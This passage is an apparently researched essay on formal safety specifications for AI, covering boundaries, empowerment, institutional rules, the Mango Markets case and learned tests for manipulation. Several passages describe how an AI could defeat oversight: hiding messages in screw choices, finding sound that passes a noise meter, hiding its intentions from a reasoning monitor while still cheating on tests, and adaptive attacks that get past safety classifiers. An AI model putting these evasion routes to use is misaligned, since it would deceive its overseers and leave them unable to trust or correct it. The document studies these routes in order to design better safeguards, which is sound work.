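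Suppose a woman watches a coin land outside the boundary and remembers the result. Her memory depends on the coin, but only through her eyes, so infiltration is zero. If instead her eyes are shut and somebody sends a pulse into her brain whenever the coin lands heads, infiltration is one bit. The boundary approach treats this kind of bypass as a violation.

The formula can miss bypasses, though. If the woman watches the coin while the pulses arrive, her perceptions already contain the result, so infiltration falls to zero even though the current still enters her brain. An attacker who sends the pulse every time, regardless of the coin, also scores zero, because an event that is certain carries no information. Critch allows the bits to be combined over time using either an average or a maximum, but a one-second stabbing would barely affect an average over an 80-year life.

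Dalrymple later gave a causal definition that avoids some of these problems, in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024). He starts with a simplified model of a person, in which the world affects her through her senses. An action pierces her boundary if it makes that model's predictions worse relative to those of the best model that has the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary anywhere. The pulse pierces her boundary even if it comes every time, because a model limited to her senses can't explain its effect on her.

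This definition is a problem for anyone who wants to work only with physics. Dalrymple emphasises that boundaries divide an abstract causal model, not physical space. To tell whether an action pierces a boundary, a verifier therefore needs a model of how people normally perceive, move and decide.

### From an assault to a conversation

| Event | Does the influence bypass the interface? |
|---|---|
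| Assault | Yes. A knife changes the body directly, not through the senses. |
| Pandemic | Yes, if the model of the person treats infection as different from ordinary breathing |
| Cancer | No. It develops inside. |
| Letter | No. It reaches the reader through the eyes. |
| Persuasive conversation | No, unless it goes beyond what the model counts as normal |

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expects boundaries to help against violence and pandemics but not against cancer. Treating cancer could even conflict with the rule, because treatment has to cross the boundary to reach the tumour.

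The pandemic is a harder case than the assault. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that many viruses don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in much as it lets in nutrients. The commenter couldn't see how to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences. One way is to model the whole person. Such a model can predict what someone will do after breathing clean air, but not that they will collapse from an infection they neither noticed nor chose. The distinction then depends on how the modeller describes a healthy person.

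Another commenter asked Dalrymple about several borderline cases. He thought that enclosing an occupied house in concrete would probably pierce the occupant's boundary, because people can normally walk out to the street, but that it would make no difference if the occupant were already a prisoner. Destroying all of someone's food without touching them would almost surely not count as piercing their boundary. He concluded that a specification also needs a handful of positive goals, such as clean water, food and a habitable atmosphere. Withholding a cure from a dying person would definitely not count, since he doesn't treat a failure to help as an effect of the AI system.

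Dalrymple says that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, though a sound that damages the listener does. Offering someone a bad trade, knowing that an advertisement they have just seen will make them accept it, definitely doesn't. Showing them the advertisement "maybe" does, if its effect goes beyond the usual range of human interaction. But that range already includes a great deal of harmful advertising, which Dalrymple calls a weak point of the concept.

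Boundaries therefore do little about the harms in dispute. A written warning that a bank is failing reaches a depositor through her eyes, just as a birthday card does, and joining a queue to withdraw money violates nobody's boundary. People can also lose control to an AI system without a boundary violation. One critic imagined a system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Dalrymple's positive goals would rule out the resulting famine, but not the years of growing dependence before it.

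Some commenters on the 2024 post expected every definition to have such gaps. One gave an example in which Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he torments people Steve cares about and never tells him. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary. Protecting those people's boundaries as well would close this gap, but the commenter argued that a clever AI system would find other gaps that no human had thought of. Another commenter claimed that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. A reply noted that this claim came without a step-by-step argument.

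### Surgeons and consent

A rule that protects boundaries can also forbid too much. In a February 2024 dialogue, *So I just want to check*, Dalrymple gave the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. If an AI system protected all boundaries, it would block the scalpel, and the patient would have no way to stop it.

An AI system that only has to respect boundaries itself can avoid the problem by leaving surgery to people. But Dalrymple had earlier proposed that AI should eventually act as a "night watchman" that protects each citizen's boundaries from other citizens. Such a system has to distinguish a surgeon from an attacker, even though both use a blade.

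Critch's theory allows for consent by distinguishing between crossing a boundary and violating it. For example, suppose two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information crosses both boundaries, but neither organism violates the other's, because each followed its own decision rule in opening its membrane. An organism's decision rule gives the probabilities of its next internal state and actions, given its current internal state, actions and perceptions.

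Biologists might one day write such a rule down for a paramecium, but for a patient it would be a model of how she makes up her mind, which the boundary was meant to replace. And if an AI system talked her into the operation, whether her consent was genuine becomes a question about persuasion, the weak point of the concept. Dalrymple wants "boundary protocols" to handle consent. He said in the dialogue that they would be strictly better than his current version of boundaries, but he didn't yet see how to fill in the mathematical details.

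### Which mental influences to allow

A 2024 forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI paper centered on the same weakness. The commenter who raised it was probably Joe Collman, who wrote the follow-up replies. He had seen no plausible specification that was both achievable and sufficient. Boundaries seemed achievable to him, but they couldn't let in desirable mental influences while keeping out undesirable ones. As a test case, he suggested writing a specification that would allow his ideas to change radically but would not allow an AI system to drive him insane.

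In a reply that appears in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple proposed to avoid the need for a physical specification by restricting how very capable AI systems influence people's minds. Under his proposal, until someone solves the full problem of aligning AI with human values, systems at ASL-4 and above (a level in Anthropic's safety policy) should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on beforehand. For instance, a system could design a cheaper battery, and people might change their minds about electric cars once the battery was on sale, but the system could not argue with them about cars.

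He accepted that this rules out general-purpose chatbots at that level of capability, but argued that AI could still transform the economy because people could agree on specifications for narrower uses. The rule restricts channels, so a gate could enforce it. In his comment on boundaries, he had suggested that isolated AI supervisors of roughly human ability could reject any action that someone might interpret as a meaningful message. The supervisors would still have to judge what counts as meaningful.

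#### Messages hidden in designs

Dalrymple himself pointed out that a malicious system could still hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of the designs it produces. If an engine has 100 places where either of two screws would work equally well, the choice of screws can carry 100 bits, enough for 20 letters at five bits each. Ammann would close this channel by requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

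Dalrymple preferred to train the system to avoid needless complexity and to choose evenly among equally complex solutions. He expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025.

Collman objected that the proposal would prevent only direct manipulation by a malicious superintelligence, and he expected more from something called "guaranteed safe". A system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which adds no complexity. He doubted that reducing any simple quantity necessarily makes a system safer, unless it is reduced so far that the system does nothing useful. He thought a system that can help in ways nobody had considered can also do unforeseen harm.

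#### Paralysis and lock-in

Collman also worried that a cautious specification would paralyse the system or make it lock the world into whatever path seemed least harmful. Dalrymple agreed that the approach was most likely to fail through paralysis, but he thought developers could specify some ambitious tasks without causing it. In his example, robots install solar panels without harming animals or making irreversible changes to existing structures, and talk to people only from a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks would not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

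These robots are useful, and the script removes most opportunities for persuasion. Extending the approach to other work is harder. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* asked how the plan would allow AI systems to run household robots, write software for people's computers or design a superhumanly efficient factory. Household robots work around people all day, and software often communicates with its users.

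To guard against lock-in, Dalrymple proposed comparing the outcomes when an AI system pursues its goal with the outcomes in histories where the goal is met anyway, and penalizing the system for any difference. Suppose the goal is to get solar panels for a town, and the mayor is re-elected in half of the histories where the town gets them anyway. If the AI system's plan made her re-election certain, the penalty would be log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

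This discourages the system from fixing outcomes unrelated to its task. However, someone has to supply the 50%, which is a prediction about voters. Wei Dai, another forum participant, had questioned an earlier version of the idea on similar grounds. Almost anything an AI system does will affect the future unpredictably, and Dai didn't see how a definition could permit all of those effects and still forbid the system from spreading propaganda.

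Dalrymple's last safeguard was a time limit on the system's goals. Collman objected that such a limit also seems to remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards. He added that people might want some of the outcomes the penalty discourages, because no specification includes everything they care about. They did not reach agreement. Dalrymple had described a class of useful systems that say almost nothing, but neither had a rule for a system that talks freely.

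### Measuring human power

Loss of control suggests a different condition. A specification could protect people's influence on the world instead of protecting them from the world's influence. The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats a person's actions as the input of a communication channel and the resulting state of the world as the output. Empowerment is the channel's capacity:

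*empowerment in state s = max I(A ; S′ | s),*

where *A* is the action, *S′* is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the available actions.

Suppose someone has a stop button for an AI system. If the system stops when, and only when, she presses the button, she has one bit of empowerment. If the button works only half the time, she has about 0.32 bits, and if it never works, she has none. When each of *n* actions reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is log₂ *n* bits, so eight such actions give three bits.

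Because the formula takes a maximum over ways of choosing, it requires no information about what the person wants or will do. It can also measure a gradual loss of control. If a city's residents can bring about 1,024 different outcomes this year but only 512 next year, their control has fallen by one bit, even if every step that led to the loss was legal.

For the same reason, the measure can't detect manipulation. The woman still has one bit if an AI system persuades her never to touch the button, or if she depends on the system so much that she wouldn't dare to stop it. Even with this formula, the world model must include people, because the effect of one person's actions often depends on what others do. For example, a complaint to a regulator changes something only if an official acts on it.

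In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to measure power more realistically. They consider how well people could pursue a wide variety of possible goals, given their limited rationality and the social norms they follow. Their measure could therefore reflect that a stop button gives people less power if its manual is 400 pages long. They combine everyone's power into a total that gives extra weight to people who have little. The method doesn't require knowing which goal a person has, but it calculates power from a given world model, so somebody still has to describe how people reason and which norms they follow.

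The empowerment score for an election depends heavily on whether the measure counts voters individually or as a group. Suppose ten million people choose between two candidates as if by tossing coins, and one more person votes. Her vote decides the result only if the others tie, which happens about once in 4,000 elections. Voting therefore gives her about 0.00000005 bits of empowerment, so abolishing elections would hardly change anybody's score. Treating the electorate as a single agent raises the score to one bit, but someone then has to specify who belongs to the electorate and how its votes become a decision.

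Empowerment is also awkward as a strict limit. An AI system that may never reduce anyone's options can't buy the last seat on a train. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by making human power the system's objective instead of a constraint. They recommend maximising it only "softly", so that the system favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. They conclude that this might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly. That would make it a useful design principle, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep control.

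### When a strong optimiser works against the condition

Soft maximisation is a precaution against Goodhart's law, which applies to measures of power as much as to tests for manipulation. Suppose a resident can choose among eight wallpaper designs and also has a working stop button for the AI system that runs her house. She can bring about 16 outcomes, which gives her four bits of empowerment. If the system removed the button and offered 1,024 designs, she would have ten bits. A system that chose between these two arrangements by empowerment alone would therefore remove the button.

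A strict limit can fail in a similar way. Suppose an engineer enforces the 80-decibel rule with an ordinary noise meter. These meters usually subtract decibels from low tones, because people hear them less well, and at 20 hertz they subtract about 50. A 130-decibel rumble at 20 hertz would read as roughly 80, although its pressure is over 300 times that of an 80-decibel tone. Music almost never contains such a sound, so the meter works well in concert halls. But an AI system that searched for ways to disturb people while keeping the meter's reading within the limit could find the rumble quickly.

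An engineer can correct the sound meter because sound damages the ear in only a few ways, which physiologists can study. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a conversation can mislead someone. A limit therefore works best against an optimiser when it blocks the only physical route to the harm, as a limit on contact force does for crushing, and is weak if it restricts something that merely tends to accompany the harm, such as design complexity.

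Proof doesn't remove this weakness, because a system that provably never violates Q can still do any harm that Q permits. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 draft made the related point that any system able to find a plan that satisfies the theorem also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem.

Dalrymple's defence is to check each plan against a large set of world models. Any malicious plan should fail under at least one model, which is enough to reject it. The set must not be so large that every useful plan is rejected too, which is the problem with worst-case assumptions about human behaviour. The same commenter thought that finding such a set was much of the difficulty, and that a small example should exist if the idea was sound. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and had such an example on his list of things to demonstrate.

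Using more world models helps when the system exploits an error in a model, but not when the specification omits the harm. Even if every model correctly described the missing stop button, the system would still choose the wallpaper. To find such omissions, Dalrymple wants automated testers to search for trajectories that satisfy the specification but people would strongly reject. This should catch many gaps before a system is in use, but it is a form of testing, so a more capable system may find a gap that the testers missed.

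Some gaps in a set of physical limits are easy to find but hard to close in physical terms. An AI system could respect every limit on force, sound and bodily boundaries while buying a controlling stake in a city's water company. The purchase would not immediately change the pipes, pumps or water. A rule against it would have to refer to shares, owners and voting rights.

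## Writing specifications in institutional terms

A company's share register records who owns its shares, so a rule against taking over a water company can be exact without mentioning pipes or pumps. Banks, courts and electoral offices keep similar records of balances, permissions and votes. Some researchers therefore accept that a safety proof needs a social layer, and try to write it in the formal terms institutions already use, so that outsiders can audit it.

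Suppose the water company has a million shares with one vote each. The rule might be:

*At every time t, the accounts that the AI system controls hold at most 100,000 shares.*

A gate at the system's broker could refuse any order that would break this rule. Nobody would have to predict how other people behave, because the rule restricts only the system's own purchases.

Institutional records also have an advantage over measurements because they partly determine the facts they record. Unlike a thermometer reading, which has no effect on a room's temperature, an entry in the shareholder register is a large part of what makes someone a shareholder, because, as Searle argued, such facts hold through collective acceptance. A model that takes its facts from the register is therefore unlikely to be wrong about who may vote.

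The difficult word in the rule is "controls". If the system pays five strangers to buy 90,000 shares each and vote as it suggests, they and the system together have 550,000 votes, a majority, although the register shows six owners, none with more than 10%.

### Rules about what counts as what

In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a logic for institutional rules in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*. Its central expression is

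*A ⇒ₛ B,*

which means that A counts as B in institution *s*. For the water company, A might be "the seller has signed the transfer form and the company secretary has entered the buyer in the register", and B might be "the buyer owns the shares". If the company has this rule and recognises that A is true, a program can infer that the buyer is the owner as far as the company is concerned.

The subscript matters because institutions can disagree. A religious ceremony may count as a marriage for a church but not for the state, so anyone who writes a specification about marriage has to choose whose rules apply.

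Jones and Sergot also distinguish the power to create an institutional fact from permission to create it. In one of their examples, a church forbids a priest to marry a couple of mixed faith unless they promise to raise their children in the church's religion. If he marries them without the promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are still married. An AI system with a company's banking password could likewise have the power to make payments without permission. If the company has forbidden payments above $10,000, the bank still treats them as valid when the system makes them. A verifier that checked only whether payments were valid would pass a system that made forbidden ones.

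In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a way to write down permissions for AI agents. In their example, an agent may rebook an employee's trip on its own only if the flight is domestic, the cabin class is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise it has to ask a person. A program can check each condition against a booking record.

Armesto and Kolb's framework also covers combinations of steps. A company may allow an employee to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but forbid anyone to approve a payment they drafted. A program that checked one step at a time would miss the violation, so the rule has to apply to the whole trajectory. The framework is conceptual, and they present no experiments. They caution that "authorized" means only that an action fits the institution's current policy, which may be a bad one.

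### Law as code

Programmers have translated parts of the law into code. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language designed for the way lawyers write, with general rules followed by exceptions. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and put each piece of code next to the paragraph it translates, so that other people can compare the two. When the researchers translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

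Another of their examples is the US tax rule on selling a home. In simplified form, owners pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit, or $500,000 for a married couple filing together, if they have owned the home and used it as their main residence for at least two of the past five years. A single owner who qualifies and makes a profit of $300,000 pays tax on $50,000.

A program can do this calculation correctly every time, but it can't decide which home is the main one for someone who divides the year between two. Officials decide that from evidence such as where the owner works and which address appears on their bills. The program takes the officials' decision as an input, so a proof about the program covers only what happens after they have made it.

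### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Some institutional rules take effect without anyone's judgement. US stock exchanges halt all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Level, after a close of 6,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
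| 20% | 4,800 | No more trading that day |

The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. An engineer could prove that an exchange's software always follows these rules, because the index is calculated from recorded prices and the exchange controls its own halts.

Such a proof wouldn't show that halts calm investors. At the start of 2016, China introduced a similar rule that halted trading for 15 minutes at 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors who saw the index approaching a limit rushed to sell while they still could, much as depositors in the bank-run model withdraw because they expect others to.

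The specification "The index never falls by 7% in a day" is as exact as the halting rule. But a verifier would still have to predict how other investors would respond to an AI system's trades, as with bank runs.

Institutions can also revise their records. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some trades went through at a cent or less per share and others at $100,000. That evening, the exchanges and FINRA, which supervises US brokers, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the last price before that period. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

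Suppose a share cost $40 just before 2:40. The exchanges cancelled the trade if the seller got $15.90 for it, but a seller who got $16.10 had to accept the loss. Existing rules allowed the exchanges to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they chose the threshold, a 60% change in price, only afterwards, so no program could have applied it at the time. The exchanges later set more of their thresholds in advance, but anyone who writes a specification about completed trades still has to decide when a trade is final.

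### The Mango Markets case

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange run automatically by a program. Users could bet on the price of the exchange's own token, MNGO, through contracts called perpetual futures. They could also borrow cryptocurrency against the current value of their positions. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used these features to borrow more than $100 million, nearly everything on the platform. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how he did it.

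Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite positions in them, so that one gained whatever the other lost when the price of the MNGO token changed. He then bought large quantities of the token on three other exchanges. This drove up the price, and he borrowed against the account that had gained. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, the other position rose in value, and he borrowed against that one too.

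For example, suppose each position covered 100 million tokens and the price rose from 4 cents to 54 cents. One account would gain $50 million and the other would lose $50 million, so Eisenberg would be no richer overall. But he could borrow against the first account's gain and leave the loss in the second.

Four days later, he admitted on Twitter to what he called a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said his actions were legal. He returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's governing body, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

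#### The conviction and its reversal

In 2024, a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the case was the Justice Department's first involving open-market cryptocurrency manipulation.

In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false statement to the platform. Mango Markets had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan or keep enough collateral. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implicitly represented that his collateral was valuable and not manipulated, but the judge found no basis for this in the platform's rules. He also gave no weight to the platform's use of the word "borrow". In a passage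 that TRM Labs quotes, he wrote that it could have been "'Access Collateral,' 'Utilize Assets,' or anything else".

The judge vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that the offences took place in New York. Eisenberg was elsewhere at the time. Prosecutors pointed out that one of the platform's users was in New York and that one of the other exchanges relied on a technology supplier there, but the judge considered these links too weak. He still found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, and WilmerHale notes that prosecutors in another district could charge him with that manipulation.

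Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department had to decide whether to prosecute Avraham Eisenberg again on the two vacated charges. In 2026, prosecutors appealed his wire fraud acquittal, arguing that it "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) also lists a contract dispute in a federal court in Wyoming.

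Other defendants have cited the ruling. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a 2026 hearing for two brothers accused of exploiting cryptocurrency trading bots in a $25 million scheme. Their trial had ended with a hung jury, and a defence lawyer compared the scheme to Eisenberg's.

#### Reading manipulation off a ledger

A verifier with Mango Markets' complete ledger could have proved that all of Eisenberg's transactions there followed the program's rules. Their compliance mattered for the fraud charge, because the rules determined what he had promised. It didn't settle whether he had manipulated the market, because, as WilmerHale explains, the court judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango Markets allowed.

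According to WilmerHale, prosecutors in manipulation cases often struggle to show that a price did not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Someone who sincerely expected MNGO to become valuable could have placed the same orders on the three exchanges and left the same records in their ledgers. To tell the two buyers apart, an investigator needs to know why each one bought and which other accounts each one owned.

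A designer could have blocked the scheme without defining manipulation, for instance by valuing collateral at its average price over the past week. If MNGO had cost 54 cents for one hour and 4 cents for the rest of the week, the average would have been about 4.3 cents, and the $50 million gain in the example would have counted as about $300,000. The designer could also prove that the program always used the average. But the rule would stop honest users from borrowing promptly against real gains, and would fail against an attacker who could keep the price high for a week.

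Traditional markets have the same difficulty. WilmerHale also discusses Mark Johnson, a bank's head of currency trading, whose client ordered about £2.25 billion in 2011 at the 3 p.m. benchmark price. His traders began buying pounds before the client placed the order, and the bank bought £1.2 billion in the six minutes before 3 p.m., when the pound reached its highest price of the day. Buying in advance can protect a bank from price movements and get the client a better deal, but the bank can also use it to profit at the client's expense.

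A jury convicted Johnson of fraud in 2017, and he served a two-year sentence. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected one of the legal theories used to convict him, and an appeals court later overturned the conviction, although the record of his trades had not changed.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention defining such concepts by how a group of wise people would judge the outcome. A specification could similarly define manipulation as whatever a competent court would call manipulation. To use this definition, a verifier needs a program that predicts the court's judgement, and the obvious candidate is a neural network trained on past cases.

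### Learned tests for human concepts

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a separate scale, using the same criterion as for world models.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe. |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
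| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks connect some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | A specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety, which take substantial effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The trading halt fits Level 3. Level 4 is the most direct attempt to bring concepts such as manipulation into a formal specification. People write the logical structure, and neural networks trained on examples supply the concepts that nobody can define by hand. Such a specification might require that

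*the probability that M(conversation) ever exceeds 0.5 is at most one in a million,*

where *M* is a network that scores conversations from 0 to 1 for manipulation.

This helps with Fodor's endless list of physical forms, because a network may recognise a kind of bribe or threat that was not among its examples. But people can't read the definition it has learned. The proof guarantees that *M* will give low scores, which rules out manipulation only to the extent that *M* is right.

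#### What the training data leave open

Training data may not determine the concept. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss reward learning, in which a program infers what people want from evidence such as their choices. Most kinds of evidence fit several answers about what people want, even when the data is unlimited.

Suppose a patient always prefers full recovery to chronic pain, and chronic pain to death. On a scale where recovery is worth 1 and death 0, chronic pain could be worth 0.9 or 0.1. Both values fit all those choices, but she should accept an operation that cures half of patients and kills the other half only if the value is 0.1. A program could learn more by asking about risky choices, but it would then need assumptions about how her answers relate to what she wants. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many of these methods are highly sensitive to such assumptions.

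#### Learned tests under optimisation

Learned tests are also subject to Goodhart's law. Suppose 10,000 messages would persuade a customer to buy something, 1,000 of them are manipulative, and *M* catches 99% of those. If *M* accepts all the honest messages, 9,010 messages pass, including ten manipulative ones. A system that chose randomly among the messages that pass would send a manipulative one about once in 900 times. If the manipulative messages were the most persuasive, a system that always chose the most persuasive message that passes would send a manipulative one every time.

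Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large neural network as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other networks to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers for the imitations' approval. When they did this by generating many answers and keeping the best, the large network's score roughly followed

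*score = d × (α − β × d),*

where *d* measures how far the optimisation had moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. The score rises until *d* reaches α/2β and then falls, although the imitation's own score keeps rising. Larger imitations generally held up better.

Training a system against an AI judge can also teach the system to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read the written reasoning of another that was learning to program. The judge was good at noticing when the other model planned to cheat on its tests. When the researchers penalised the reasoning the judge flagged, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and still cheated.

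Filters against misuse have a mixed record. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that attempts to get forbidden information from its model succeeded 86% of the time without a pair of learned classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a public challenge that followed, four participants got past all eight levels. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, including learned filters, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

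These results support using learned tests as alarms, since a filter that stops most attacks is useful. They give much less support to a proof that treats the test as the definition of harm. Manipulation may also be harder to test for than forbidden information or cheating, because people disagree about the correct labels. Researchers can run a program to find out whether a model cheated, but they have no similar way to check whether a sales conversation was unfair.

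Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once. If three networks each missed 1% of manipulative messages and their errors were independent, only one manipulative message in a million would get past all three. But networks trained on the same examples probably share many of their errors, and a system that searches for messages that pass all three will target those shared errors.

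### Eliciting and auditing specifications

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. These criteria can take the form of a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. For example, a society might accept one accident per decade that kills one person, but only one per 100,000 years that kills a hundred people.

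Ammann writes in the thesis of ARIA's programme that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people's trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully. She wants tools that help people express what they know and want, even when the knowledge is hard to put into words or divided among several people. She also wants tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions in a draft.

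Suppose a bank considers a rule that pauses withdrawals once customers have taken out 25% of deposits in a day. An auditing tool might generate a case in which 26% of deposits leave the bank without any panic when a large employer pays its annual bonuses. The staff who handle the payments may already know that this happens every December, even if nobody asked them about it.

#### Combining what people want

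Even well-informed people may want different thresholds. Ammann's goal is a specification close to what the affected public would endorse after reflection. She is interested in letting diverse groups deliberate and in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences, including when those preferences are only partly known. A classic method, the Nash bargaining solution, gives each option a score for how much each party would gain compared with having no agreement. It then chooses the option with the largest product of gains. With invented scores, the result might be:

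| Pause at | Depositors' gain | Bank's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 25% | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 | 14 |

The method selects 25%. The bank can't change this by doubling all its scores, because that doubles every product. But the result depends heavily on who takes part, and the mathematics doesn't determine who should. If small firms that must pay wages on time joined the talks with gains of 1, 2 and 9, the products would become 16, 60 and 126, and the method would select 50%.

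#### What an audit adds to a proof

A proof can establish that the bank's program always pauses withdrawals at the chosen threshold, while an auditor can investigate whether the affected groups took part in choosing it, whether the recorded withdrawals really happened, and whether accounts in different names belong to the same person. At Mango Markets, an auditor could have asked why the platform lent money without requiring borrowers to repay it. Someone proving only that the program followed its rules would not have needed to ask this.

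Audits also have limits. An auditor who checks 300 accounts at random and finds that all of them list the right owner can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all accounts list the wrong one. This is useful evidence about ordinary errors, but the audit would probably miss five strangers among 100,000 shareholders who secretly vote on behalf of an AI system. To find them, the auditor needs tips, payment records or the power to question people.

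An audit also goes out of date as people change their behaviour. Ammann therefore wants monitors that compare new observations with the world model while a system runs. If the bank's proof assumes that customers never withdraw more than 2% of deposits in an hour, and they withdraw 6%, the monitor can alert the staff that the proof no longer applies. Someone must then have the authority to stop the system or reverse its decisions, as the exchanges did after the flash crash.
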